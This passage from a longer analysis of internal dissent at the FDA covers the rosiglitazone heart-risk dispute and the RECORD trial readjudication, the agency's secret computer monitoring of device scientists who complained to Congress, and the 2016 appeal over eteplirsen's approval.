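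In October the safety office repeated its recommendation in writing. It conceded that it lacked definitive proof but argued that the danger was serious enough to outweigh the uncertainty. The Office of New Drugs wanted a stronger label and a new trial. Janet Woodcock, who headed the drug center, kept rosiglitazone on sale, and in November the label gained a boxed warning about ischemia. *Avandia's Black Box* (RPM Report, 2007) treated the outcome as a win for the Office of New Drugs and a sign of the safety group's low standing. Pouwels and van Grootheest point out that rosiglitazone would probably have left the market in 2007 if the safety office had had the power to withdraw it.

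In 2008 the FDA changed the burden of proof for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, a sponsor had to show that the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk of major cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If the upper bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the agency could require another trial after approval. The change partly addressed Graham's complaint that the FDA treated drugs as safe until somebody proved harm.

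### Marciniak reads the case records

European regulators had wanted a heart-safety trial when they approved rosiglitazone in 2000, and GlaxoSmithKline ran RECORD in response. The 4,447 patients took either metformin and a sulfonylurea, two older types of drug, or rosiglitazone with one of the two. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, a review, includes the final results, which were published in 2009. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.99 for cardiovascular hospitalization or death (interval 0.85 to 1.16). This excluded an increase of more than 20 percent, as the researchers had set out to do. For heart attacks the ratio was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63).

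The heart attack result did not contradict Nissen and Wolski's estimate of 1.43, which falls within its confidence interval. *Setting the RECORD straight*, a 2010 critique in *JAMA*, reports that a journal's editors had made a similar objection to the interim results, telling the researchers to remove or modify a claim that the trial contradicted the pooled analysis.

RECORD was also open-label, so doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. A blinded committee judged the events, but it saw only those that local investigators reported and the trial's staff passed on. Careless counting tends to hide differences, as Mosholder had argued, so it can help the sponsor of a trial meant to show no important difference.

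Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader in the FDA's division of cardiovascular and renal products, examined the trial's case report forms, in which investigators record what happens to each patient. He reviewed 549 forms from 56 sites and found a major problem in one of every four, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. At the July 2010 advisory meeting, he criticized the open-label design and said the trial's staff had mishandled cardiovascular events in a biased way. He thought there had been more heart attacks than the sponsor reported, according to Healio (2010). He said the FDA would have found the design unacceptable if it had seen the protocol in advance.

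RECORD had so few heart attacks that a few missing cases could change the result. The original committee confirmed them in 64 patients on rosiglitazone and 56 in the comparison group. If 12 more patients on rosiglitazone had had heart attacks, the ratio would rise from 1.14 to about 1.36, close to Nissen and Wolski's figure. If the 12 were split evenly between the groups, it would be about 1.13. Whether the errors Marciniak had found favored one group therefore mattered more than how many there were.

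The *JAMA* critique also suggested that RECORD had missed most heart attacks, because its heart attack rate of about 0.5 percent a year was less than a third of that in a similar pioglitazone trial. This evidence is weaker if the other trial was PROactive, the best-known pioglitazone trial, because PROactive enrolled patients at high cardiovascular risk.

Ellis Unger, another FDA cardiology expert, disagreed with Marciniak about RECORD. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) attributes the dispute partly to different ideas of a reviewer's job. A reviewer who relies on the sponsor's tables cannot find events omitted from them. But one person searching for errors may find the ones he expects, so trials usually have at least two physicians judge each event separately. Karen Mahoney, also at the FDA, took a middle position. She said RECORD was the only new randomized evidence on the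 drug's heart effects since 2007 but could not answer every question.

### The votes and restrictions of 2010

By the time of the meeting, the FDA was also under political pressure. In February 2010, Senators Max Baucus and Charles Grassley released a report suggesting that GlaxoSmithKline failed to publish studies. BioCentury's *FDA's safety project* (2010) reports that the senators also accused FDA managers of causing thousands of preventable heart attacks by ignoring staff who wanted the drug withdrawn.

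Of the 33 advisers who met in July, 21 thought the data raised significant concern about ischemic heart disease compared with pioglitazone. Only seven had the same concern about deaths. Twelve voted to withdraw the drug, 10 for restrictions and stronger warnings, seven for stronger warnings alone and three for no change. I.M. Matters' *FDA panel divided on rosiglitazone* (2010) gives these counts, which leave one member unaccounted for. Withdrawal received the most votes, but 20 members voted to keep the drug available. Pink Sheet (2010) observed that FDA leaders could cite the vote to support either course.

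The two FDA offices kept the positions they had taken in 2007. The safety office recommended withdrawal, while John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs, opposed any new restrictions. On September 23, a week after the drug center adopted its Equal Voice policy, Woodcock chose a compromise. New patients could take rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their blood sugar and they could not take pioglitazone. Existing users who were benefiting could continue. Doctors had to document that each patient qualified, and patients had to acknowledge the risks.

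Cardiovascular Business' *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve* reports that Woodcock wrote that the evidence of ischemic risk was "not robust or consistent". But several kinds of data pointed to a danger, and no reliable evidence refuted them. She also saw no such risk with pioglitazone. That was a sensible basis for a restriction, since most patients could take another drug and would lose little if the suspicion was wrong. The FDA posted her memorandum online with those of Jenkins and the safety office, so outsiders could compare her reasons with the arguments she had rejected.

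European regulators recommended suspending the drug. Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA commissioner, attributed the agencies' different decisions to their different legal powers. Pouwels and van Grootheest were not convinced, because the FDA's decision implied that some patients would benefit on balance, and the European regulators could not identify any such group.

Woodcock also ended TIDE, a trial comparing rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, and ordered an independent review of RECORD. According to MDedge, she expected the review to provide the answers needed to decide rosiglitazone's future. A review of old records could not replace a direct comparison with pioglitazone, which most patients would take instead, but continuing TIDE would have meant giving many people a drug that the agency now wanted almost nobody to start.

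### The Duke readjudication

GlaxoSmithKline hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute to review every death and every suspected heart attack and stroke in RECORD. Duke's staff searched the original database by computer, read the case report forms and asked trial sites for missing documents. They removed information about each patient's treatment, and then two physicians, working separately, judged each event. If the two disagreed, a committee of at least three decided. The physicians judged 314 deaths, 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes.

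*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reported almost the same results as the original committee. The hazard ratio for a heart attack was 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59). For cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke combined, it was 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17), compared with 0.93 before. For death from any cause, it remained 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08).

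Duke counted 11 heart attacks that the original committee had not, five on rosiglitazone and six in the comparison group, and rejected three others. The original committee's errors did not favor rosiglitazone, which was fairly strong evidence against one of Marciniak's claims.

But the physicians thought that 35 percent of the events they reviewed had too little information to decide confidently. They had no way to find heart attacks that investigators had never reported, or to correct other biases from the open-label design. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the work, and members of RECORD's steering committee helped write the paper. Nissen objected in NEJM (2013) that Duke "could only adjudicate what was provided to them by GSK".

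At a new advisory meeting in June 2013, FDA medical reviewer Preston Dunnmon called Duke's work "well conceived, well executed, and comprehensive", as MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reports. Marciniak disagreed, saying that RECORD was "too inadequately designed and conducted to provide any reassurance" (Healio, 2013). According to Pink Sheet's *Avandia Review Endorsement Aided By Good Data, Cultural Shift On Safety* (2013), the mortality figures persuaded the committee that the FDA could relax the restrictions. Deaths are a better guide than heart attacks in an open-label trial because investigators are less likely to miss or misjudge them, and Duke knew the survival status of 96 percent of the patients.

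The FDA then asked the reviewers who had taken part in the meeting what to do. Pink Sheet's *FDA Polled Review Staff On Avandia REMS Changes* (2013) reports that they favored ending the special program for rosiglitazone, but that the leaders of three offices in the drug center preferred to lift the limits on distribution and keep training for prescribers. This time the managers were more cautious than most of their reviewers. Nissen called lifting the restrictions "regulatory hubris". The agency later decided it no longer needed the program.

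### Why the estimates differ

In 2013 GlaxoSmithKline began sharing patient-level data from its trials with outside researchers. Wallach and colleagues used data from 33 rosiglitazone trials with 21,156 patients. The odds of heart attack, heart failure or death, taken together, were 1.33 times as high on rosiglitazone (1.09 to 1.61). Duke's 0.95 was for a different combination of outcomes, which included strokes and left out heart failure. The odds ratio for heart failure alone was 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09), which accounted for much of the increase Wallach and colleagues found. The two analyses' results for heart attacks were much closer.

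| Analysis | Ratio for heart attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 pooled trials (2007) | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) |
| RECORD, original committee (2009) | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) |
| RECORD, Duke (2013) | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Patient-level data, without RECORD (2020) | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |
| Patient-level data, with RECORD (2020) | 1.11 (0.94–1.32) |
| Patient-level data and summaries of other trials, without RECORD (2020) | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |

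Any increase in heart attack risk between 3 and 32 percent is consistent with all six confidence intervals. An increase of 15 percent would be hard to detect in a trial of RECORD's size, but it would mean about 800 additional heart attacks a year among a million users, based on RECORD's rate of 5.4 per 1,000 patients a year.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers define a heart attack. In 26 of 29 trials, Wallach and colleagues found more heart attacks in the patient-level data than earlier researchers had found in the sponsor's summaries. They identified events by the medical terms in the trial records, without a new expert committee. In RECORD, they counted 167 heart attacks on rosiglitazone, while the original committee had confirmed heart attacks in only 64 patients. A broad count misses fewer real events but includes more doubtful ones. Wallach and colleagues left RECORD out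 of their main analysis because it included a period of observational follow-up.

The trials also differed in their patients and in how many they assigned to each treatment. Across the 33 trials, 1.24 percent of patients on rosiglitazone had a heart attack, compared with 1.43 percent of the others, which makes the drug look protective. The ratio rises above 1 only when researchers compare patients within each trial and then combine the results, as Mosholder did with the antidepressant trials.

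Trials without heart attacks are also a problem, because a ratio cannot be calculated from two zeros. Researchers either drop these trials or add a small number to each count, often 0.5. Suppose 200 patients take rosiglitazone and 100 take something else, and nobody has a heart attack. Adding 0.5 to each count produces an odds ratio of about 0.5, as if the drug had halved the risk. A correction that allows for the unequal groups gives a ratio of 1. The choice of method matters for rosiglitazone because many of its trials had few or no events. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 trials, of which 15 had no major cardiovascular events and another 21 had them in only one group. In two-thirds of the 54, more patients dropped out of the comparison group than the rosiglitazone group. If researchers stopped recording heart attacks in patients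 who dropped out, rosiglitazone would look worse than it was.

The comparison drug also matters, because RECORD tested rosiglitazone against metformin and sulfonylureas, while Woodcock had to consider whether patients would be safer on pioglitazone. Wallach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 16 observational studies in which rosiglitazone users had more heart attacks, heart failure and deaths than pioglitazone users. The TIDE trial was meant to compare the two drugs, but it was never completed.

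### Judging a dispute without a winner

The safety office got part of what it wanted in 2010, but nobody has since shown convincingly that rosiglitazone causes heart attacks. Depending on whether it does, the FDA either restricted the drug too late and relaxed the restrictions too soon, or kept patients from it because of a false alarm. The FDA's procedures therefore can't yet be judged by whether the dissenters were right.

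The agency's treatment of the arguments is easier to judge. The safety office presented its case to outside experts twice, and Woodcock gave written reasons for accepting only part of it. Marciniak's criticism of RECORD led to a re-examination of the trial's records, which did not support his central claim that the errors were one-sided. He was still a medical team leader in 2013, when he told another committee that his colleagues were wrong. Johann-Liang, whose objection was the best supported, had already left the FDA.

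## Medical device reviewers, 2008–2014: complaints to Congress and monitored computers

A group of scientists in the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health (the device center) took their objections to Congress, the incoming president and the press. The FDA then secretly recorded what five of them did on their work computers.

### Scans for breast and colon cancer

The dispute began in 2007 over devices that help doctors find breast and colon cancers. The scientists thought managers were using the 510(k) process for devices that needed extensive clinical trials. Manufacturers can bring many devices to market through this process by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must be at least as safe and effective and raise no new safety questions. The other route, premarket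 approval, is slower and stricter.

On October 14, 2008, eight FDA physicians and scientists wrote to Representative John Dingell, chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. They claimed that managers had "corrupted the scientific review of medical devices", according to *POGO's Angela Canterbury Testifies on Limitless Surveillance at FDA*. In January 2009, nine FDA employees sent a similar letter to President-elect Obama's transition team. Their main example was the April 2008 approval of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, according to an account on the website of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. The scientists accused the head of the Office of Device Evaluation and her subordinates of coercing and intimidating staff.

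Six days after that letter, the *New York Times* quoted internal FDA documents about a similar product from the company iCAD, which the agency was still reviewing. One reviewer feared that it would miss cancers and that its false marks would lead to needless biopsies. In March 2010 the newspaper reported that managers wanted to approve a General Electric (GE) application to use CT scans for colon cancer screening, despite repeated objections from scientists. CT scans expose patients to radiation, which is a greater concern for healthy patients. In both cases, the public learned of the objections before the FDA had decided, but only because somebody had leaked companies' confidential applications.

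### Screenshots every few seconds

GE's lawyers complained to the FDA on April 16, 2010. Six days later, a contractor installed monitoring software on the laptop of Robert Smith, a medical officer whom the *Times* had quoted. The inspector general of HHS, the FDA's parent department, reported in *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) that managers had other reasons to suspect him. An audit had found that only Smith had opened certain leaked files without a valid reason, and supervisors thought he was writing reviews for his colleagues. The inspector general found no sign that managers had considered any response other than monitoring.

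The FDA began monitoring a second scientist, Paul Hardy, in May and three more in June. It had stopped monitoring all five by October 9, 2011.

The software, called Spector, took a screenshot every few seconds and logged each keystroke, including passwords. A second program, EnCase, copied hard drives and any memory sticks plugged into the computers. The contractors had a short list of search terms but could not restrict Spector to them, so they looked through tens of thousands of screenshots by hand. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a joint staff report for Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, describes the captured material, which included private email, messages to lawyers and congressional staff, and draft whistleblower complaints with notes in the margins. The inspector general found no evidence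 that anyone had read the keystroke logs or logged into a private email account.

The monitoring became public in January 2012, when six current and former device center staff complained about it in a federal lawsuit (Gaffney 2012, *Whistleblowers Accuse FDA of Monitoring Correspondence to Congress About Medical Device Concerns*). That May, a contractor preparing the monitoring records for printing put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website for six days. They included confidential company documents, the kind of material whose disclosure the FDA had been investigating. In July, the *Times* used the records in an article that described an "enemies list of sorts" (excerpted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *In Vast Effort, F.D.A. Spied on E-Mails of Its Own Scientists*).

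### Was the FDA looking for a leak?

The FDA told Grassley that GE's complaint and the article about the company had prompted the monitoring, "not any communication to Congress". The dates support this, because the monitoring began within a week of GE's letter and 18 months after the scientists first wrote to Dingell. Grassley (2012) replied that an FDA "scoping document" had targeted future messages to congressional offices. The inspector general found no evidence of such targeting and concluded that those messages were collected because Spector captured everything.

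Managers soon knew that the monitoring was picking up contacts with Congress, because a contractor's report of June 3, 2010 listed a member of Congress and congressional staff among the scientists' contacts, but nobody narrowed the search. Jeffrey Shuren, the device center's director, testified to congressional investigators that the problem "didn't dawn on" him. His executive officer, Ruth McKee, who had drawn up the search terms, said she had thought monitoring was "fair game".

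Shuren also gave a reason why administrators and computer technicians had run the inquiry. As he understood it, a commissioner had told the FDA's Office of Internal Affairs to stop investigating employees who had made allegations against the agency, because Grassley had objected to such investigations. Agents from that office had questioned Andrew Mosholder about a leak in 2004. If Shuren was right, an instruction meant to protect whistleblowers had left the inquiry to people with no investigative training and no legal advice.

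The joint staff report also criticized the choice of software, because screenshots record only what a person does after monitoring begins, and the GE leak had already happened. A contractor told the inspector general that the FDA had no good way to trace old messages sent through private webmail. But his colleague testified that they could have searched past email on the FDA's own servers, and that to his knowledge nobody had. Shuren answered "Not to my recollection" when investigators asked whether the agency had ever found proof that Smith gave confidential information to the press.

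The monitoring did turn up other disclosures. Shuren reported that Smith had emailed information about devices under review to a former FDA scientist, and in spring 2011 the device center apologized to several companies for information that one of its employees had leaked the previous summer. The emails may have had a legitimate purpose. According to the plaintiffs in the 2012 lawsuit, Smith, who was also a lawyer, had been helping current and former colleagues prepare a complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers.

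### What the investigators concluded

In May 2010, the FDA first asked the inspector general to investigate the leak. He declined within four days, saying there was no evidence of a crime and that whistleblower law might protect the disclosures. After a second request, he opened a case in July, but the Justice Department decided in November not to prosecute. The joint staff report describes the inspector general as refusing every request and omits the July case.

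In his 2014 review, the inspector general concluded that the device center's concern about leaks was reasonable. But the FDA had no policy on monitoring employees, and he found no evidence that it had asked its lawyers beforehand whether the search was legal or whether the five scientists were whistleblowers. He left the question of legality to the courts, but Issa and Grassley's staff called the surveillance unlawful where it covered messages to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel.

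House Democrats defended the FDA at a hearing that month. The Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) reports that they cited the inspector general's conclusion that the surveillance was "reasonable". The inspector general had called only the suspicion behind the surveillance reasonable.

The Office of Special Counsel widened its inquiry in 2012 after what it called "new and troubling allegations" of retaliation. That June it warned all federal agencies against monitoring designed to target disclosures to the Office or to inspectors general, but did not mention Congress. An interim FDA policy of September 2013 required senior officials to authorize any monitoring in writing, consult lawyers and keep the search narrow. The staff objected in their joint report that officials could still read protected messages if the software happened to capture them.

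### The scientists and their claims

Four of the five monitored scientists lost their jobs. The FDA put Smith on leave on July 7, 2010, and let his appointment expire at the end of the month. It did not renew another scientist's appointment that November. In December it told a third that it would dismiss her for releasing agency information, though it later took her back on a temporary appointment that ran until September 2013. The Public Health Service terminated Hardy, one of its officers, in October 2011. According to the joint staff report, the monitoring had uncovered no disclosures by him except to Congress. The fifth scientist still worked at the device center in 2014.

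Smith's managers had wanted to let his contract lapse two years earlier, but the commissioner's office made them renew it. Shuren testified that Smith and his supporters had created a "toxic" workplace in which colleagues were afraid to speak and reviews stalled. Although Smith was suing Shuren, the testimony does suggest that managers wanted Smith gone for reasons besides his letters to Congress.

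In *Hardy v. Hamburg* (2014), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the allegations, "if true, are troubling", but dismissed the case without ruling on them because he lacked jurisdiction. Federal employees must normally take a retaliation claim to the Office of Special Counsel and then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

In 2009 and 2010, the inspector general looked into the scientists' allegations of misconduct involving the devices. The watchdog group POGO (2011) asked the health secretary to have the matter investigated again. The Special Counsel at first sided with the scientists. Pink Sheet's *FDA Email Spying* reports that her office concluded that two devices approved over scientists' objections probably endangered the public, and that this led to a new inquiry.

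The US Special Counsel closed the case in October 2015 without substantiating the claims (Brennan, 2015, *US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated*). One claim was that GE's colon software needed premarket approval because it had a new intended use, screening people without symptoms. The FDA commissioner responded in a report that the agency had already cleared an older device for that use. The other claim was that managers had approved a Carestream mammography machine although it might be worse at showing tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. The commissioner called the data behind this claim "highly subjective" and "of no clear clinical significance".

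This counts against the scientists, but the FDA was judging its own approvals. The Special Counsel decided only that the FDA's findings appeared reasonable. The inspector general found documents missing from the approval files and took no position on whether the approvals were right. The case also did not cover the mammogram-marking software that was prominent in the scientists' early complaints.

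### What a reviewer may disclose, and to whom

An FDA reviewer who wants to warn people about a device usually relies on data that belong to its manufacturer. Companies might submit less if competitors could read their applications, so several laws require the reviewer to keep the data secret. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes the main ones. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1905, forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets or confidential business information without legal authority. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also makes it a crime to reveal trade secrets submitted to the FDA. The agency's regulations add further limits, and a reviewer often may not even disclose that an application exists.

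The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, by contrast, forbids agencies to punish employees for disclosing information that they reasonably believe shows a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a violation of a law or regulation, an abuse of authority, or serious mismanagement or waste of money. The employees do not have to be right, so the findings of 2015 do not by themselves remove the device scientists' protection. Courts have applied the act to disclosures to the press as well as to officials.

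The act does not protect a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law". In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, a case about an air marshal, that this exception covers only disclosures prohibited by statute, not those prohibited only by an agency's own regulation. The ruling may help a reviewer who reveals only that an application exists, but it is little help to one who gives a reporter the company's data, because the criminal statutes still apply.

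Disclosures to Congress have separate protection. A law dating from 1912 bars interference with federal employees' right to give Congress information, and the ban on revealing trade secrets in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts disclosures to Congress.

| Recipient | Safety concern without company data | Concern with confidential company data |
|---|---|---|
| The press | Protected | Doubtful, since criminal statutes may forbid it |
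| Congress | Protected | Generally protected |
| Office of Special Counsel or an inspector general | Protected | Protected |

A reviewer can therefore lawfully show her evidence to people who can investigate the FDA, but usually not to patients or to outside scientists who could check her analysis. Shuren apparently thought the law allowed more disclosure. A colleague recalled him saying that employees could give confidential information to the press if they believed the FDA was ignoring an urgent danger to public health.

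Some device reviewers may also fall outside the usual protections. Smith had a term appointment, and Julian Nicholas, another plaintiff, had worked at the FDA as a contractor. The two sides disputed whether the civil service law covered either man. Protection against surveillance is also weak. The inspector general thought that singling out an employee for monitoring could count as retaliation. A broad search that happens to catch protected messages is harder to challenge, and the employee may not find out about it for years.

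Complaints through official channels have sometimes worked better. The Office of Special Counsel's *Unclear Standards for Scientific Review and Stifling of Scientific Dissent* (2022) describes a complaint from the FDA's tobacco center that led managers to rewrite their procedure for scientific disputes and train staff in it. The whistleblower welcomed the changes but said scientists would still need courage to challenge a system that "discourages dissenting voices".

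That route depends on an independent Special Counsel, and in February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, about a year into his five-year term. In January 2025, Trump had ordered a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career federal staff who influence policy, and the government issued final rules for it in February 2026. Employees moved into the category cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. They must also rely on their own agency to enforce the ban on retaliation, because the whistleblower act excludes policy-making jobs. The category seems a poor fit for a reviewer who only assesses applications, but the government could more easily argue that it covers a director who signs approvals.

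## Eteplirsen, 2016: a formal appeal to the Commissioner

The device scientists took their complaints outside the FDA, but in 2016 Ellis Unger appealed to the commissioner through the agency's own process. Unger, who had disagreed with Thomas Marciniak over rosiglitazone in 2010, by then ran the office responsible for eteplirsen (Exondys 51), a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and would normally have signed the decision on it. He and his reviewers wanted to refuse approval, but Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug center, overruled them.

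Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, reported on the dispute to Commissioner Robert Califf in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (2016). The agency later published her report with Unger's appeal and Woodcock's memorandum, so each side's arguments are available in its own words.

### A shorter version of a missing protein

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one in 3,600 boys. Mutations in a single gene leave their muscle cells with almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions the cells when muscles contract. Fat and collagen gradually replace the muscle. The boys lose the ability to walk in childhood or adolescence and die of heart or lung failure in their teens, twenties or thirties. In 2016 doctors treated them with steroids, but the FDA had not approved any drug specifically for the disease.

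Cells read a gene in groups of three letters. In many Duchenne patients, a missing stretch of the dystrophin gene shifts the grouping and makes the rest unreadable. Eteplirsen makes the cell skip one more segment, exon 51, which restores the grouping. The cell can then produce a shortened dystrophin like that of people with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease. About 13 percent of Duchenne patients have a mutation for which this could work.

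Sarepta Therapeutics, the sponsor, first tested eteplirsen's effect on walking in a trial of 12 boys. Four received 30 mg per kilogram of body weight each week, four received 50 mg and four received a placebo. After 24 weeks the placebo group switched to eteplirsen. The main clinical measure was how far the boys could walk in six minutes, and the drug showed no effect on that distance at 24 weeks or at 48 weeks, during the trial's extension.

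After that, the only possible comparison was with untreated boys from other studies. Robert Temple, by then a deputy director of the drug center, told the advisory committee that the FDA accepts such comparisons for some rare, fatal diseases with a predictable course (RAPS, 2016). But after about three and a half years of treatment, the review team could not distinguish the treated boys from untreated ones.

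Unger also distrusted comparisons in which everyone knew who was getting treatment. In the 1990s, he recalled, surgeons used lasers to make channels in the hearts of patients with severe chest pain, and small studies without a proper control group reported large gains in exercise time. Later trials with a sham procedure found no benefit. At thirty days, 6.8 percent of patients who had the operation had died, compared with 0.8 percent of those who did not have it.

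### Three parts in a thousand

Sarepta's other evidence was that eteplirsen increased dystrophin, which the company measured in two ways. Immunohistochemistry counts the muscle fibers that contain any dystrophin, while a Western blot measures the total amount. A fiber with only a trace of the protein counts as positive in the first test but adds almost nothing to the amount measured by the second.

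A 2013 paper on the trial reported large increases in positive fibers, and a Sarepta press release promoted the results. The FDA then had three pathologists reread the stored images without knowing which samples came from treated boys. They found an increase only in the low-dose group. The four boys who had switched from placebo to eteplirsen showed no increase. The original Western blots were too flawed to interpret.

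With the FDA's help, Sarepta improved its methods and took new biopsies after 180 weeks. It had usable pre-treatment samples from only three of the boys, so it added samples from six untreated boys outside the trial. The new biopsies also came from a different muscle. In June 2016, the FDA obtained better data from a second trial, with samples from the same muscle in each boy before treatment and after 48 weeks.

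| Samples | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, week 180, 11 boys | Fibers with any dystrophin | 17.4%, compared with 1.1% in nine untreated samples |
| First trial, week 180, 11 boys | Amount of dystrophin | 0.93% of normal on average, compared with at most 0.37% in untreated samples |
| Second trial, week 48, 12 boys | Increase in the amount of dystrophin | 0.22 to 0.32% of normal on average |

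The range in the last row comes from three ways of handling readings too low for the test to measure reliably. Eight of the 12 boys gained 0.25 percent or less, and only one gained more than 1 percent.

By July, Unger and Woodcock both accepted that dystrophin was a suitable surrogate endpoint and that the second trial showed a real increase in it. They disagreed about whether an increase of about three parts in a thousand was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, a legal standard that no regulation defines.

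### Woodcock's case for approval

Woodcock argued that the drug did not have to turn Duchenne into Becker dystrophy. A boy who could walk for another six months or a year would still have Duchenne, but the difference would matter to his family. She therefore asked whether a small increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to produce a small benefit.

Experts had suggested that patients needed about 10 percent of normal dystrophin. Woodcock thought this figure came from older fiber-staining tests, which gave readings about 10 percentage points higher than Western blots did. She also found no clear threshold in the published cases. In one study, a patient with 4 percent of normal dystrophin needed a wheelchair at age 10, while another with 3 percent did not need one until 25.

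Her best evidence came from boys whose mutations let their cells skip an exon without any drug. On average, they kept walking about two years longer than other Duchenne patients. Staining showed traces of dystrophin in three of six such boys, while Western blots detected none in four. If those traces explained the extra two years, an amount too small for some tests to pick up could make a real difference to patients.

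She also looked at the nine boys in the first trial who could still walk at week 180 and had given a new biopsy. Those with more dystrophin had generally lost fewer points on the North Star scale, which rates activities such as standing and walking. She conceded that results on the six-minute walk were not strongly related to dystrophin.

Woodcock thought the review team worried too much about approving a useless drug and too little about refusing one that worked. A wrong refusal mostly harms patients, and those with a fatal disease may die before the FDA corrects it. Accelerated approval requires a later trial because the FDA expects some of its early judgments to be wrong. Eteplirsen was for children who had no other approved treatment, and it had appeared relatively safe. Only about 600 to 1,300 Americans could use it, which made large trials impractical. Woodcock described the approval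 as the greatest flexibility the law allowed.

She had support from scientists outside the FDA. In July 2016, UCLA researchers who treated and studied Duchenne wrote a letter expressing concern about the delay in approving eteplirsen (UCLA, 2016).

### Why the reviewers were not persuaded

Unger thought most of this argument showed only that nobody knew how much dystrophin was enough. If the 10 percent threshold was wrong, a much smaller amount might help, but that did not make a benefit likely. He also doubted that Woodcock could use published measurements at all, because laboratories got very different results from the same tissue, especially when dystrophin levels were low. Sarepta's interim chief executive had warned the advisory committee against comparing the company's results with older studies.

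That objection also weakened Unger's claim that the increase was far below the level patients needed. But the sponsor has to supply the evidence for approval, so uncertainty on both sides favored refusal. Unger had another reason to expect little from such a small increase. An enzyme can work in tiny amounts because each molecule acts many times, but dystrophin is a structural protein. He compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under 10 inches of snow. Gaining that much dystrophin from a drug after years of muscle damage would probably also help less than having it from birth.

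Refusing approval was easier to defend because a higher dose might work better. Borio noted that raising the dose in animals from 5 to 40 mg per kilogram had little effect on exon skipping, but raising it to 320 mg per kilogram increased skipping more than tenfold. The review team wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 mg per kilogram a week. Unger suggested randomly assigning the boys in the second trial to keep their current dose or take a much higher one. Other patients could meanwhile receive eteplirsen through an expanded access program, with Sarepta recovering its costs.

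This would have given patients the drug without endorsing the approved dose, but it might not have kept Sarepta in business. Woodcock told the dispute board that the company "needed to be capitalized", and that without approval it would lack the money to continue studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. The concern was realistic, since patients cannot benefit from a drug if nobody develops it. But Sarepta's finances had no bearing on whether 0.3 percent more dystrophin would help patients walk.

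Unger also warned that approval would be hard to reverse. He said the FDA had never managed to withdraw a drug because a later trial failed to confirm the benefit expected at accelerated approval. Many boys in the trials received their weekly infusions through permanent catheters, which he thought would cause serious infections and possibly deaths if the drug went on sale.

### A decision before the reviews were finished

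Woodcock had leaned toward approval since 2014, before Sarepta applied. Reviewers recalled that she brought them to between six and 12 meetings with patient groups. One reviewer told the board anonymously that the meetings were "intimidating".

More than 50 people registered to speak at the advisory committee meeting on April 25, 2016. The committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Seven members voted that the clinical results did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked, three voted that they did, and three abstained. Woodcock thought her staff had presented the issues badly. The anonymous reviewer thought the committee had lost sight of the legal standard by the end of an emotional day.

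Nine days later, Woodcock told the review team that she intended to approve eteplirsen, though she had not yet seen their draft reviews. On June 3 she wrote to Sarepta that the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days of receiving new data, if the data showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin. The results arrived on June 27 and were so disappointing that the agency did not approve the drug within the four days.

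Janet Woodcock sent her draft decision to the staff on July 11 and signed it on July 14, two days before Unger finished his own memorandum. Borio found that only John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs, had offered a substantive criticism of Woodcock's reasoning. An anonymous reviewer knew the studies Woodcock cited very well but did not comment, because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. Her early commitment may have deprived her of expert advice on the most important point.

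### The appeal

On July 5, Unger asked to appeal to the commissioner. He believed no center director had ever overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked. The center could have convened a temporary panel first, but the panel would have advised Woodcock, who was a party to the dispute. She and Unger agreed to skip it. He filed his appeal on July 18 and explicitly asked for a scientific review.

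Borio's board interviewed Unger, Woodcock, the anonymous reviewer and the center's ombudsman. On August 8 it found that Unger had been able to present his views, as he conceded, and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. Borio therefore recommended against sending the case back to Woodcock.

The board was uneasy about this result because the rules were written for disputes in which someone in the center had already reviewed the dissenter's scientific argument. Here only Woodcock had done so, and she had settled the disagreement in her own favor. The board also feared that her early involvement had discouraged debate, although it believed she had acted with the best intentions. It urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint a panel, preferably including experts from the FDA's other centers.

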